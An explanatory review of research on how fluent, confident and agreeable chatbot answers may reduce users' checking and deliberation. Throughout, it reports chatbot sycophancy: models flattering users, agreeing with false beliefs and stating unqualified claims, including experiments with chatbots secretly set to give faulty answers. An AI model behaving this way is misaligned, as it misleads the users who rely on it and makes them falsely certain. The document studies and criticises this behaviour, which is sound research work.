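# How the fluency, expressed certainty and agreeableness of chatbot answers affect how much users think

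## The three features and the chain from answer to user

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions in ordinary prose. They run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. People consult them about illnesses, homework, money, computer code and quarrels with relatives, and many check little of what they get. *Why we believe chatbots* (Jaidka and Cai, 2026) cites a study of 900 US adults' browsing, which found that those who came across an AI-generated summary clicked one of its sources in only 1% of visits.

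Convenience is the most obvious reason why users might think less when they use a chatbot. Another possible reason is the way the answers are written. The typical answer reads easily, sounds certain and sides with the user, and these features may lead the user to deliberate less. Deliberation means effortful thinking about a question before settling on an answer, including checking, looking for counter-arguments and weighing alternatives. This explanation is plausible but harder to establish than it looks, because a feature may be present every time users think less without causing it.

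### Two answers to one question

Suppose a user types, "I have some savings and a credit card debt. I think I should use the savings to clear the card. Am I right?" A plain and hedged answer might read, "Probably. The interest that card issuers charge is in most cases higher than the interest that savings accounts pay, so clearing the debt is likely to leave you better off. It may be advisable to retain some money for emergencies." A smooth and approving one might read, "You're right, and that's a smart way to look at it. Your card charges more than your savings earn, so clear it and you'll come out ahead. Keep a little back for emergencies. Debt is exhausting, and I'm glad you're tackling it."

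Both answers make the same recommendation, with the same reason and the same reservation. Neither is based on the user's interest rates, because the user never gave them, and the reason fails if the card is still in an interest-free introductory period. The approving answer still makes an unqualified claim about this user's card. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), a paper on the personal questions people ask chatbots, describes this as a general tendency of models to fill in what a question leaves out and commit to an answer instead of asking.

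**Perceived fluency** is how easy the user finds an answer to read and take in. (It is unrelated to "AI fluency", a person's skill with AI tools.) The approving answer has shorter sentences and more common words, so most readers would probably find it easier. Ease also depends on the reader, and someone who is tired or distracted will find both answers harder to read. Jargon makes the contrast clearer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compares a sentence about exercise and healthy blood pressure with a version about "hemodynamic homeostasis".

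**Expressed certainty** is how sure the wording sounds, whether or not the answer is right. The hedged answer contains four hedges in 40 words (*probably*, *in most cases*, *likely*, *may*), and the approving answer contains none. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) scores expressed certainty by having a language model rate each sentence from 0 to 100 on tone alone, with an instruction to ignore any knowledge of the subject. Hedges also differ in how much certainty they express. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) ranks "almost certain" above "very good chance", and "likely" above "probable".

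Readers differ in how much confidence they perceive in hedged answers. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) distinguish the confidence implied by a model's internal probabilities, the confidence its words express and the confidence readers perceive in them. They showed hedged answers to native speakers of seven languages, ten or fewer for each, and asked for a lower and an upper bound on how sure the model seemed. The English speakers' average range was 39% to 61%. Italian and Hindi speakers perceived more confidence in the weakest expressions than the other groups did, and Japanese speakers perceived less in the strongest. The expressions differed by language, so the wording may explain some of these differences. Speakers of the same language also disagreed, sometimes so much that their ranges did not overlap.

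**Agreeableness** covers agreement ("You're right"), praise ("a smart way to look at it") and warmth ("Debt is exhausting, and I'm glad you're tackling it"), which are separate things. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between agreement and praise with a user who believes that 18 − 12 is 5. The model replies that the user is brilliant and that the answer is 5. It could have praised the user but given the right answer, or agreed with the wrong answer without praising the user. By altering the internal activity of several models, the researchers could raise or lower agreement with false claims, agreement with true claims and praise, each with little change in the other two. Because this result is about models, it does not settle whether readers experience praise and agreement as separate things.

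A description of agreement also has to specify what the chatbot agrees with. A chatbot may agree with a user's claim, but Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, show that a reply can also contradict the claim while affirming the person, as when a chatbot tells someone who thinks they did wrong, "You did what's right for you". Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, add the user's feelings, as when a chatbot assures an angry user that anyone would be just as angry. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes praise of the person, the process and the outcome, and finds that most excessive praise exaggerates the quality of what the user has produced.

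Sycophancy means agreeing with, validating or flattering a user beyond what the facts or an impartial judgement support, so an answer is not sycophantic merely because it is pleasant. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) stress this qualification in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, because a chatbot should affirm a valid claim. "You're right" is correct for an ordinary credit card, but it would probably be sycophantic if the user had mentioned an interest-free period with a year left to run.

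The three parts of agreeableness are distinct but tend to occur together. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, rewrote chatbot replies to sound warmer while keeping their content, and trained five models on the result. The warm models, which had not been trained to agree with users, gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7 percentage points on average and by 11 points when the user had stated a false belief. In ordinary use, a warm answer is therefore also more likely to agree with the user. An observer who sees users accept warm answers without much thought cannot tell whether the warmth or the agreement is the cause.

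The savings example has the same defect, because it changes everything at once. Bharadwaj and colleagues avoid this by constructing pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature, such as length, jargon or flattery. Agreement is harder to isolate than the other features. A writer can add a compliment without changing the advice, but removing agreement usually means changing the verdict, so the two answers no longer have the same content. Certainty has a milder form of this problem, since "probably" and "certainly" are, strictly, different claims.

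### From the chatbot to the final judgement

The explanation is a causal chain. A chatbot, or the setting in which someone uses it, produces an answer with **text features**, properties that a researcher can measure without asking the user, such as ten hedges per 100 words. These produce **perceived features**, the user's own impressions of those properties, which researchers usually collect as questionnaire ratings. The impressions reduce deliberation, and reduced deliberation changes the final judgement. In the savings case, the user reads the approving answer, finds it easy, sure and friendly, never looks up the two interest rates, and moves the money. Du and colleagues propose a similar chain in a theoretical model of sycophancy, in which the user processes the answer either by quick rules of thumb or by careful scrutiny.

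Training explains much of why chatbots write this way. Developers tune them on human choices between pairs of answers, commonly through a reward model, a second program that learns to predict those choices. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically how a bias towards agreement in the choices can grow in the tuned chatbot. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that all five reward models they tested scored blunt wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. The human preference for agreement seems modest, however. In three datasets, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people favoured the more agreeable answer by only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, often where agreement was appropriate.

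The chain can break at any point. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved problems with a highly sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one, and largely failed to notice the difference. So a text feature can be present without giving users the matching impression. The feature might still affect how much they think in another way. For example, if an answer leaves out the interest-free period, the user has one less thing to check, however agreeable the answer seems. A few participants in the same study did notice the upbeat tone, and they took it as a warning that the chatbot might be making things up. Their impression presumably led them to check more, contrary to the explanation.

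### What carries an effect and what only changes its size

A **mediator** is a variable that a cause changes and that in turn changes the outcome, carrying part of the cause's effect. Perceived certainty is a mediator only if the wording makes the answer seem more certain and that impression makes the user check less. Deliberation may also be a mediator, between that impression and the final judgement.

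A **moderator** makes an effect stronger or weaker but is not a step in how the effect happens. An accountant might look up the interest rates however the answer is worded, while someone who has never compared two rates might do so only if the answer sounded unsure. Financial knowledge then moderates the effect of the wording, but it cannot mediate that effect, because the wording does not change how much users know about finance. Du and colleagues propose a moderator within the conversation. They expect sycophancy to do less harm when the chatbot also asks what makes the user so confident.

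It can be hard to tell whether a variable is a moderator or a mediator. Cheng and colleagues had participants imagine themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that either affirmed their conduct or did not. Affirmation strengthened their belief that they were in the right, more so among those who saw the adviser as objective. The researchers treat perceived objectivity as a moderator, which is reasonable if it reflects how people regard advisers in general. But if the affirming reply made the adviser seem objective, perceived objectivity could also be a mediator.

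The **indirect effect** is the part of a total effect that passes through a mediator. Suppose the approving answer cuts the average time users spend checking by four minutes, and three of those minutes are lost because the answer seems surer. The indirect effect through perceived certainty is then three minutes, and the remaining minute arises in some other way. Indirect effects can also offset each other. If sure wording removes three minutes of checking and suspicious-sounding praise adds three, the total effect is zero, and a researcher who looked only at the total would wrongly conclude that neither feature mattered.

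The treatment an experimenter varies is always the text. If she deletes the four hedges and randomly assigns readers to one of the two versions, the wording differs whether or not they notice. O'Keefe (2003) makes this point about message length in *Message Properties, Mediating States, and Manipulation Checks*. A longer message is still longer if readers fail to notice, so asking them how long it seemed doesn't check the treatment. The question measures a state of the reader, which might or might not be the mediator.

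Separating an answer's wording from the user's impression of it makes it easier to see what a given study can support. Users who find an answer sure may also check it less, but that doesn't show which words, if any, produced the impression. An experiment in which deleting hedges reduces checking does show that the wording has an effect, but not why. To conclude that deleting hedges reduces checking *because* the answer seems surer, one needs evidence that deleting them makes the answer seem surer and that this impression reduces checking, plus some reason to think that the wording affects checking through the impression. O'Keefe complains that researchers on guilt appeals commonly measured both guilt and persuasion but never reported the relation between them.

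Even if a study reports a relation between how certain readers find an answer and how much they check it, the first may not influence the second. The study randomly assigns the wording each reader sees, but not how certain the reader finds it. A trusting reader might both rate the answer as more certain and check it less.

### Thinking less, and being persuaded, trusting or wrong

Studies of chatbots often measure persuasion, trust or error, but none of these directly measures how much people thought. Someone can be persuaded by an answer after thinking hard about it for an hour. When Cheng and colleagues had people discuss a real conflict with a chatbot, those who talked to an affirming one came away about 25% more convinced that they were right than those who talked to a non-affirming one. They may have stopped thinking, or they may have thought at length about the reasons the chatbot gave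 for their side, and a rating of conviction cannot show which happened.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) sensibly uses separate questionnaire items for whether the chatbot's arguments were persuasive, whether the user trusted its information and reasoning, whether the conversation was satisfying, and whether the chatbot encouraged the user to consider other viewpoints. The last item comes closest to measuring deliberation, but it covers only the chatbot's encouragement, not whether the user then considered other viewpoints.

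Jaidka and Cai define trust as an attitude, a willingness to accept and act on a chatbot's output without independent verification, and they reserve "reliance" for the behaviour. The two can differ considerably. In a survey they cite of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, two thirds used AI regularly, but fewer than half were willing to trust it. Their definition of trust already includes not checking. If a study of deliberation uses a questionnaire that measures trust in this sense, a finding that trusting users check less is close to true by definition.

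Thinking little about an answer is also different from making an error. The user who pays off the card because the chatbot said "You're right", without looking anything up, has usually made a sensible choice, since most cards charge more interest than savings accounts pay. Another user might compare the rates with care but mistake a monthly rate for an annual one and get it wrong. Overreliance means accepting a chatbot's answer when it is wrong, so a study in which every answer is correct can't detect it, even in a person who accepts every answer unread. Many of the personal questions that *LLMs as Oracles* discusses have no correct answer. The paper raises the concern that a confident and specific reply cuts short the user's own attempt to make sense of the matter, which could happen even if the advice was good.

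## Theories of why ease, confidence and agreement might reduce checking

A fluent, confident and agreeable answer could cut short a person's thinking in several ways. Psychologists developed theories of most of these by studying trivia statements, puzzles and human advisers, so the theories may not apply to chatbots. They also differ on what should happen when an answer has one of the three features but lacks another.

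### Ease as a sign of truth

People tend to believe statements they have met before. In 1977 Hasher and colleagues had participants rate the truth of forty statements, such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals". At a later session the participants heard twenty of these again, mixed with twenty new ones, and rated the repeated statements as more probably true. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, explain this through processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes in information. Repetition makes a statement easier to process, and someone who doesn't remember the earlier encounter treats that ease as a sign that the statement is true.

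If so, anything that makes a statement easier to take in should make it more believable, even the first time someone reads it. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) asked 229 students whether statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" were true. The students called more of them true when the text stood out from the white screen, in blue or red, than when it was green, yellow or light blue. The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations. Dechêne and colleagues' meta-analysis of 70 studies put the effect of repetition at 0.49. Rhyme may work in a similar way, since McGlone and Tofighbakhsh found that people thought "Birds of a feather flock together" more accurate than "Birds of a feather flock conjointly".

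### The feeling that ends thinking

The link to deliberation comes from research on how people decide when to stop thinking, since people can believe a statement more without thinking about it less. In *Meta-Reasoning*, Ackerman and Thompson (2017) compare this process to a thermostat because people monitor how sure they feel, and that feeling starts or stops their effort.

Their best-known example is a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people first think that the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. Ackerman and Thompson hold that a first answer like this arrives with a **feeling of rightness**. To study this feeling, researchers ask participants for the first answer that comes to mind, have them rate how right it feels, and then give them as much time as they like to reconsider. People with a strong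 feeling of rightness spend little time reconsidering and seldom change their answer. Answers that come to mind quickly feel more right, whether or not they are correct. According to the theory, then, ease produces the feeling of rightness, and that feeling reduces deliberation.

In those experiments, however, people produce the answers themselves, whereas a chatbot user reads an answer from elsewhere. Shaw and Nave address this difference in their three-system theory by adding AI as a third system alongside intuition and deliberation. The nearest case Ackerman and Thompson describe is an experiment in which Topolinski and Reber showed people a problem and then a proposed solution. People accepted more solutions, both right and wrong, when the solution appeared after 50 milliseconds than when it appeared after 150 or 300. Ease can therefore affect how people judge an answer they didn't produce,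 although a delay of a fraction of a second is very different from several paragraphs of advice.

Thompson, Ackerman and colleagues (2013), in *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency*, distinguish how easily an answer comes to mind from how easily a person can read the problem. In their experiments, only the first kind of ease predicted the feeling of rightness. A chatbot's readable prose seems closer to the second kind, so it may not produce the feeling that leads people to stop thinking.

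Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues proposed in 2007 that hard-to-read text makes people uneasy, which prompts them to analyse. Their participants did better on reasoning problems in a hard-to-read font. Thompson and colleagues reproduced only part of this. In three of the four experiments that recorded time, people thought longer about hard-to-read problems, but they did not change their answers more often, and only the most able solved more problems correctly.

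Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it. They found that hard-to-read fonts slowed people slightly but didn't improve scores under any conditions, even for able participants. *The Elusive Effect of Font Disfluency on Problem Solving* (2016), a Learning Scientists blog post on this work, gives the average scores of more than 7,000 people as 1.43 out of 3 with the easy font and 1.42 with the hard one.

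That is poor support for the idea that ease reduces deliberation, but changing a font is also a poor way to test the effects of prose. Unlike a clearer font, clearer wording can help readers understand the reasoning and so spot mistakes. Easy prose could therefore increase checking, at least among people already willing to check.

### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

Under the **confidence heuristic**, people take a confident speaker to be a well-informed one. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, credit the idea to a mathematical model by Thomas and McFadyen. The model assumes that speakers sound about as sure as their knowledge warrants, and that listeners find sure speakers more persuasive. If so, when two people want the same outcome, the better-informed one will tend to prevail, even if she can't put her reasons into words. The common interest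 is essential. When a used-car dealer confidently says that a car is good for five more years, the buyer has an obvious reason to discount the claim.

Pulford and colleagues tested this by having pairs of students pick a suspect from nine photographs. On most trials, one student had a computer-made portrait that closely resembled the suspect, and the other had one that did not look much like anyone. They could talk but not show each other the portraits, and they earned money for good joint decisions. The results fitted the heuristic, which had a much larger effect in a second experiment with geometric shapes.

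A third experiment found similar effects face to face and by instant message. Written words alone therefore seem to convey enough confidence to produce the effect, which makes the heuristic more plausible for chatbots. The better-informed student also typically suggested an answer first, and the researchers think that going first may be persuasive. A chatbot usually proposes an answer before the user has settled on one, so its answer might be persuasive for the same reason, even if heavily hedged.

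Confidence and knowledge went together in that experiment, but Price and Stone (2004) separated them in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*. College students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, and his confidence also affected how knowledgeable they thought he was.

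The heuristic should matter most to people who can't assess the reasons themselves. Pulford and colleagues note that when a solution can be shown to be correct, someone who knows it can convince others by argument without sounding sure. If a user understands why the answer to the savings question depends on the two interest rates, it should make little difference to them whether the chatbot writes "probably".

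### Less scrutiny for welcome conclusions

A third theory is motivated scrutiny, in which people examine a conclusion less closely because they want it to be true. Ditto and Lopez demonstrated this in *Motivated Skepticism* (1992) by giving students a fake saliva test for an enzyme deficiency, using a paper strip that never changed colour. Some students believed an unchanged strip meant they had the deficiency, while others believed it meant they were healthy. Those who thought it meant a deficiency took longer to accept the result and were more likely to repeat the test. The study measured how much people checked, which is closer to measuring deliberation than asking them to rate how true a statement is.

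Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, apply a similar idea to chatbots but ran no experiment of their own. They argue that agreement feels comfortable and easy, while contradiction makes people uncertain and uncomfortable. Users may also not notice that their question already contains the conclusion they prefer, as in "Climate change is exaggerated, right?" If agreement does feel easy, some of its effect might come from fluency rather than from what the user wants.

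People don't always want a chatbot to agree with them. If someone suspects that a lump is cancer and the chatbot says it probably is, the answer matches what they believe but not what they hope, so motivated scrutiny predicts that they will look for reasons to doubt it. If the users in an experiment are always glad to be right, researchers can't tell whether they accept an answer because they already believed it or because they wanted it to be true.

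### Where the predictions differ

Suppose the chatbot tells the user with the credit card, in short, confident sentences, that using the savings to clear the debt would be a mistake. The fluency and confidence theories predict little checking, but motivated scrutiny predicts a good deal, because the user hoped to hear the opposite. The predictions are reversed for a clumsy, hedged answer that agrees with the user. An experiment that varies fluency, confidence and agreement separately could therefore distinguish between the theories.

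The theories also differ on when the effect should fade. Reber and Unkelbach cite evidence that ease affects judgements of truth most when it is unexpected, for example when an easy statement follows several harder ones. Someone who reads chatbot prose all day presumably expects it to be easy, so its ease may have little effect on their judgement. Confident wording should lose its influence once the user finds that the adviser is often wrong. Motivated scrutiny should have no effect when the user doesn't mind what the answer is, as with the boiling point of ethanol.

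People may also stop thinking for reasons these theories don't cover. Ackerman and Thompson describe evidence that the longer people work on a problem, the less confidence they require before answering. Some gave answers they were only 20% confident in, even when they could have replied "I don't know". A user who accepts a chatbot's answer while still doubting it may just not want to think about the question any longer. If users checked little even when their confidence was low, that would count against an explanation based on the feeling of rightness.

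### Whether the cues still track accuracy

Reber and Unkelbach argue that ease is a reasonable guide to truth if most of the statements a person meets are true. They use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. Suppose that 90% of the statements someone has met are true, and that repetition makes true and false ones equally easy to process. Then 90% of the easy statements are true, so a person who believes them will usually be right.

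Ease contributes nothing to this calculation, though, because the 90% is just the share of statements that are true. The person would do equally well to believe the difficult ones. Ease is informative only if true statements are easier to process than false ones. Reber and Unkelbach argue that they might be, because people should come across true statements more often. The Great Pyramid, for example, has one true height and any number of false ones.

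Chatbots weaken that reason because they can state a false height as readably as the true one, even if nobody has repeated it. Jaidka and Cai describe the fluency of chatbot answers as decoupled from their accuracy. A person who believes a usually correct chatbot will still usually be right, but the ease of its prose won't help them notice when it is wrong. Unkelbach found that people who had practised on easy statements that were all false later distrusted easy statements. Chatbot users might also learn to stop relying on ease, but they would have to find out which statements were false.

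The confidence heuristic has a similar weakness, because it works only if speakers sound about as sure as their knowledge warrants. Jaidka and Cai point out that standard tests of language models reward confident guesses over admissions of uncertainty, so wrong answers may be worded as confidently as right ones. The assumption of common interest may also be wrong. Germani and Spitale argue that companies that want users to return have a reason to prefer agreeable answers. Chatbot users have no reason for suspicion as obvious as a car dealer's interest in making a sale.

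Agreement can also be good evidence, but only to the extent that the adviser would have disagreed if the user were wrong. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites tests by Wang and colleagues in which users stated an incorrect belief with words such as "I believe the answer is X". Models from seven families agreed 63.7% of the time on average. Agreement from such a model is weak evidence, and a user who treats it as an independent second opinion will become overconfident.

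### How a careful reasoner can go wrong

Batista and Griffiths offer a rival account in which the user takes no shortcuts, unlike in the theories above. Their user is an ideal Bayesian, who starts with some degree of belief in each hypothesis and revises it correctly after every example, but is mistaken about one thing, which is where the examples come from.

For example, suppose a woman is trying to discover a rule about sets of three numbers, and knows that 2-4-6 fits it. She thinks the rule is equally likely to be "even numbers that rise by two" or "any even numbers". For simplicity, say the narrow rule allows 10 sets and the broad rule allows 40, including those 10. The broad rule is true. She tells the chatbot that she suspects the narrow rule, and it replies with 8-10-12.

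The chatbot chooses examples to fit her suggestion and would show her the same ones whichever rule was true, but she assumes that it picked 8-10-12 at random from all the sets that fit the true rule. The chance of seeing that set would then be 1 in 10 under the narrow rule and 1 in 40 under the broad one. Because the example is four times as likely under the narrow rule, her odds on that rule rise from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. A second example of the same kind raises the odds to 16:1, or 94%, and a third to 64:1, or just over 98%. Her arithmetic is correct, but she is now almost certain of a false rule.

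If the chatbot had ignored her suggestion and picked at random from all 40 sets, each example would have had a three in four chance of refuting the narrow rule. The chance of three in a row fitting the rule is 1 in 64. Batista and Griffiths show more generally that a user who sees unbiased examples eventually settles on the true hypothesis, if it is among those she is considering.

They also prove that users who receive biased examples learn nothing on average. Suppose many users start by giving the narrow rule and the broad rule a probability of 50% each. Half suggest the narrow rule, half suggest the broad one, and each user gets an example that fits their own suggestion. Those who suggested the narrow rule now give it a probability of 80%. Of those who suggested the broad rule, a quarter see an example that fits both rules and also give the narrow rule 80%. The rest see an example that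 rules it out and give it zero, so the average for this group is 20%. The average across all users is still 50%. As the examples accumulate, nearly all the users become certain, and half of them are certain of the wrong rule.

This can happen even when people think just as hard. The woman could spend an hour on each example and still reach 98%, because she never sees the information that would change her mind. Similarly, if the chatbot lists only the good reasons for paying off the card, the savings user may check each reason carefully and find it sound, yet may still be wrong to treat the list as a fair sample.

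On this account, a person can become overconfident while thinking just as much as before, although some kinds of deliberation would help. The woman could ask for a set that breaks her rule, or wonder how the chatbot was choosing. Even suspicion may not fully protect a user. *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket*, a United Nations University article, describes a similar model by Chandra and colleagues in which a user who knows that the chatbot is biased towards agreement can still become falsely certain, because its replies contain some real information and the user can't simply ignore them.

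### The number-rule experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested their account with a version of a task that Wason devised in 1960. Wason's participants proposed sets of three numbers to discover a hidden rule, and mostly proposed sets that fitted the rule they already had in mind. In the new version, a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supplied the sets. The 557 participants started from 2-4-6, and the hidden rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, they saw a set, stated their best guess at the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely that guess was to be correct.

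Each participant used one of five versions of the chatbot. One had instructions to offer sets that fitted both the participant's guess and the true rule, and another to offer sets that fitted the true rule but not the guess. A third drew on a fixed list of random even numbers. The default version and an "agreeable" version had no instructions about which sets to choose, but the agreeable one had instructions to validate the participant's thinking enthusiastically.

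| Version of the chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Sets that broke the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Agreeable | 11.8% | not given in the text |
| Sets that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who saw random sets found the rule five times as often as those who used the default chatbot. Most people who saw random sets still failed, but on average they became much less sure of their guess. Users of the default chatbot became slightly surer, although almost all of them were wrong. Dropout slightly complicates the confidence figures, since 16% of those who saw random sets gave no final rating, against 2% of those whose sets fitted their guess.

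The comparison that tested the theory most directly gave a weaker result. Sets that fitted the guess led to fewer discoveries than sets that broke it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .143). One possible reason is that a set such as 2-8-14 rules out "rising by two" but not "rising even numbers". Random sets are usually out of order, so they would tend to rule out both.

Batista and Griffiths conclude that the default chatbot behaves like one that gives users confirming examples. Their evidence is suggestive but indirect, because they infer this from the two versions' similar outcomes. Users of the agreeable version found the rule about twice as often as users of the default version. They didn't test that difference, but nothing in their results suggests that enthusiastic validation made discovery harder than the default did. In this task, the choice of examples seems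 to have mattered more than the tone.

Batista and Griffiths report no measure of how much participants thought, so the experiment doesn't show that deliberation stayed the same. Participants also could not propose sets of their own, which was the main way to check a guess in Wason's version. If they had been able to, agreement might also have made them less willing to test their guess. The results do show that biased examples can be enough to produce misplaced confidence.

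### The dispute over the word "sycophancy"

The chatbot in this model has no motive, and the user's false certainty results from how it selects examples. Germani and Spitale think the word "sycophancy" is misleading because a sycophant flatters people to gain an advantage, and they argue that a language model has no advantage to seek.

They propose "complacency" instead, meaning a tendency to leave users' claims unchallenged. They argue that calling models sycophantic encourages people to blame the model's supposed character and overlook the developers who rewarded agreement. Developers can be sycophantic because they have motives. They add that researchers can measure complacency without guessing at motives, for example by counting how often a model accepts a false premise or offers an unrequested correction.

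The warning about motives is fair, but researchers already measure sycophancy in much the same way. Fanous and colleagues, whom Batista and Griffiths cite, counted how often models abandoned a correct answer after the user disagreed, which doesn't require judging motives. "Complacency" is also a poor word for unprompted praise, since telling users that they are brilliant goes well beyond leaving their claims unchallenged. Jaidka and Cai already use "algorithmic complacency" in this field to describe something different, users overestimating how often confident or elaborate answers are correct.

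Whether or not a chatbot has motives, a user who suspects it of flattery might still discount its agreement, much as a car buyer discounts a dealer's confidence.

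## Experiments on whether chatbot answers reduce deliberation

Researchers need to know whether people who consult a chatbot think less at all before asking whether fluency, certainty or agreement makes them do so. They can't observe deliberation directly, so they have to infer it from what people do or say.

### How researchers measure deliberation

The simplest measure of deliberation is time. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) found that people choosing between two cars took about 1.6 minutes with a search tool built on a language model and 3.4 minutes with an ordinary search engine. Some of that difference is presumably time spent opening web pages rather than thinking. People can also take a long time because their attention has wandered.

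Records of checking, such as follow-up questions and clicks on sources, measure deliberation more directly, but they miss any checking that people do in their heads or on paper. Eye tracking also records what people look at, but *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review of such studies, warns that gaze patterns alone don't show that people have put the information together.

Another method is to plant wrong answers and count how many people accept them. This measures overreliance well but deliberation only indirectly. Someone may think hard and still miss the mistake, or reject the answer without thinking because they distrust AI. Reflection tests use puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, in which a tempting wrong answer comes to mind first. A correct answer suggests that the person reconsidered that first answer, unless they already knew the puzzle or copied the solution from a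 chatbot.

Researchers can also examine the length and detail of people's own reasoning, for example by counting the arguments in an essay, but the chatbot may have supplied those arguments. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) reports an experiment in which between 64% and 94% of the participants in each group with a chatbot wrote essays that overlapped with its wording, although few pasted text directly.

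Finally, researchers can ask people how much effort they put in. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a study in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more cognitive engagement than students who used traditional methods, but did worse on a test. Self-reports may therefore not match performance, and surveys in which people rate their own critical thinking have the same weakness.

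### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, combined planted errors with a reflection test to look for **cognitive surrender**, which they define as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people use a tool such as a calculator for part of a task but keep reasoning themselves.

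In three preregistered experiments, with hypotheses and planned analyses recorded in advance, participants typed answers to seven reworded reflection puzzles. Most had a ChatGPT window, running OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, 238 people could use the chatbot and 121 could not. Those with access opened it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The table shows the share of puzzles that participants solved, including those on which they did not open the chatbot.

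| Experiment and condition | No chatbot | Chatbot set to be correct | Chatbot set to be faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Access to the chatbot also made people more confident in their answers. In the first experiment, their average confidence was 77%, compared with 65% for people without access, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who happened to have more puzzles that the chatbot answered wrongly were not significantly less confident.

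The share of faulty answers that people followed, four in five, overstates the chatbot's influence, because the faulty answer was the tempting one and many people would have given it anyway. Participants followed a faulty answer on about 42% of the puzzles where the chatbot was set to be wrong, yet they solved only 14 percentage points fewer of those puzzles than people without a chatbot did. If the chatbot affected only those who opened it, roughly one in three of the faulty answers that people followed replaced a correct answer they would otherwise have given.

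The second experiment, with 485 participants, tested time pressure. Everyone could use the chatbot on all but one randomly placed puzzle, and 228 people had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered accuracy on the puzzle without the chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%, but it barely changed how often people followed faulty answers (74.6% without the limit and 72.3% with it). Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, the limit lowered accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when the chatbot was correct and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was faulty. Shaw and Nave counted running out of time as a wrong answer, so worse reasoning doesn't fully explain these drops.

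In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned $0.20 and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned straight away whether they were right. They overruled 42.3% of faulty answers, compared with 20.0% in the comparison group. They also followed correct answers slightly more often, so they hadn't just become suspicious of all the chatbot's answers. This suggests people can often catch the errors when they have a reason to try.

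However, payment and feedback didn't clearly reduce the harm from a faulty chatbot. They also improved people's unaided answers, so the loss from having a faulty chatbot was about 19 percentage points with payment and feedback and 12 without. The comparison is rough because the unaided figures come from one puzzle per person, but there is no sign that the loss shrank.

Shaw and Nave then pooled the experiments with a small online sample, for a total of 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials. When participants consulted the chatbot and got a faulty answer, they followed it 73.2% of the time, which Shaw and Nave count as surrender. In 19.7% of these cases they overruled it and were right, which Shaw and Nave count as offloading, and in the remaining 7.1% they overruled it but were still wrong. With payment and feedback, surrender fell to 57.9%. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow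 faulty answers, while people who enjoyed effortful thinking or scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

These labels go beyond the data because they are based only on the final answer. Someone who worked through the chatbot's explanation line by line and found it convincing counts as having surrendered. Shaw and Nave predict that surrender also leads to shorter justifications, but they report no data on justifications, and their main text gives no results for response time. The experiments are good evidence that people accept wrong answers from a chatbot and feel sure of them, but weaker evidence that people stopped thinking.

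### Whether fluent, confident wording was the cause

Shaw and Nave attribute surrender partly to the chatbot's "fluent, confident outputs", which they think users treat as authoritative. In a Wharton Executive Education article (2026), Shaw also says that AI sounds confident and "carries few markers of doubt".

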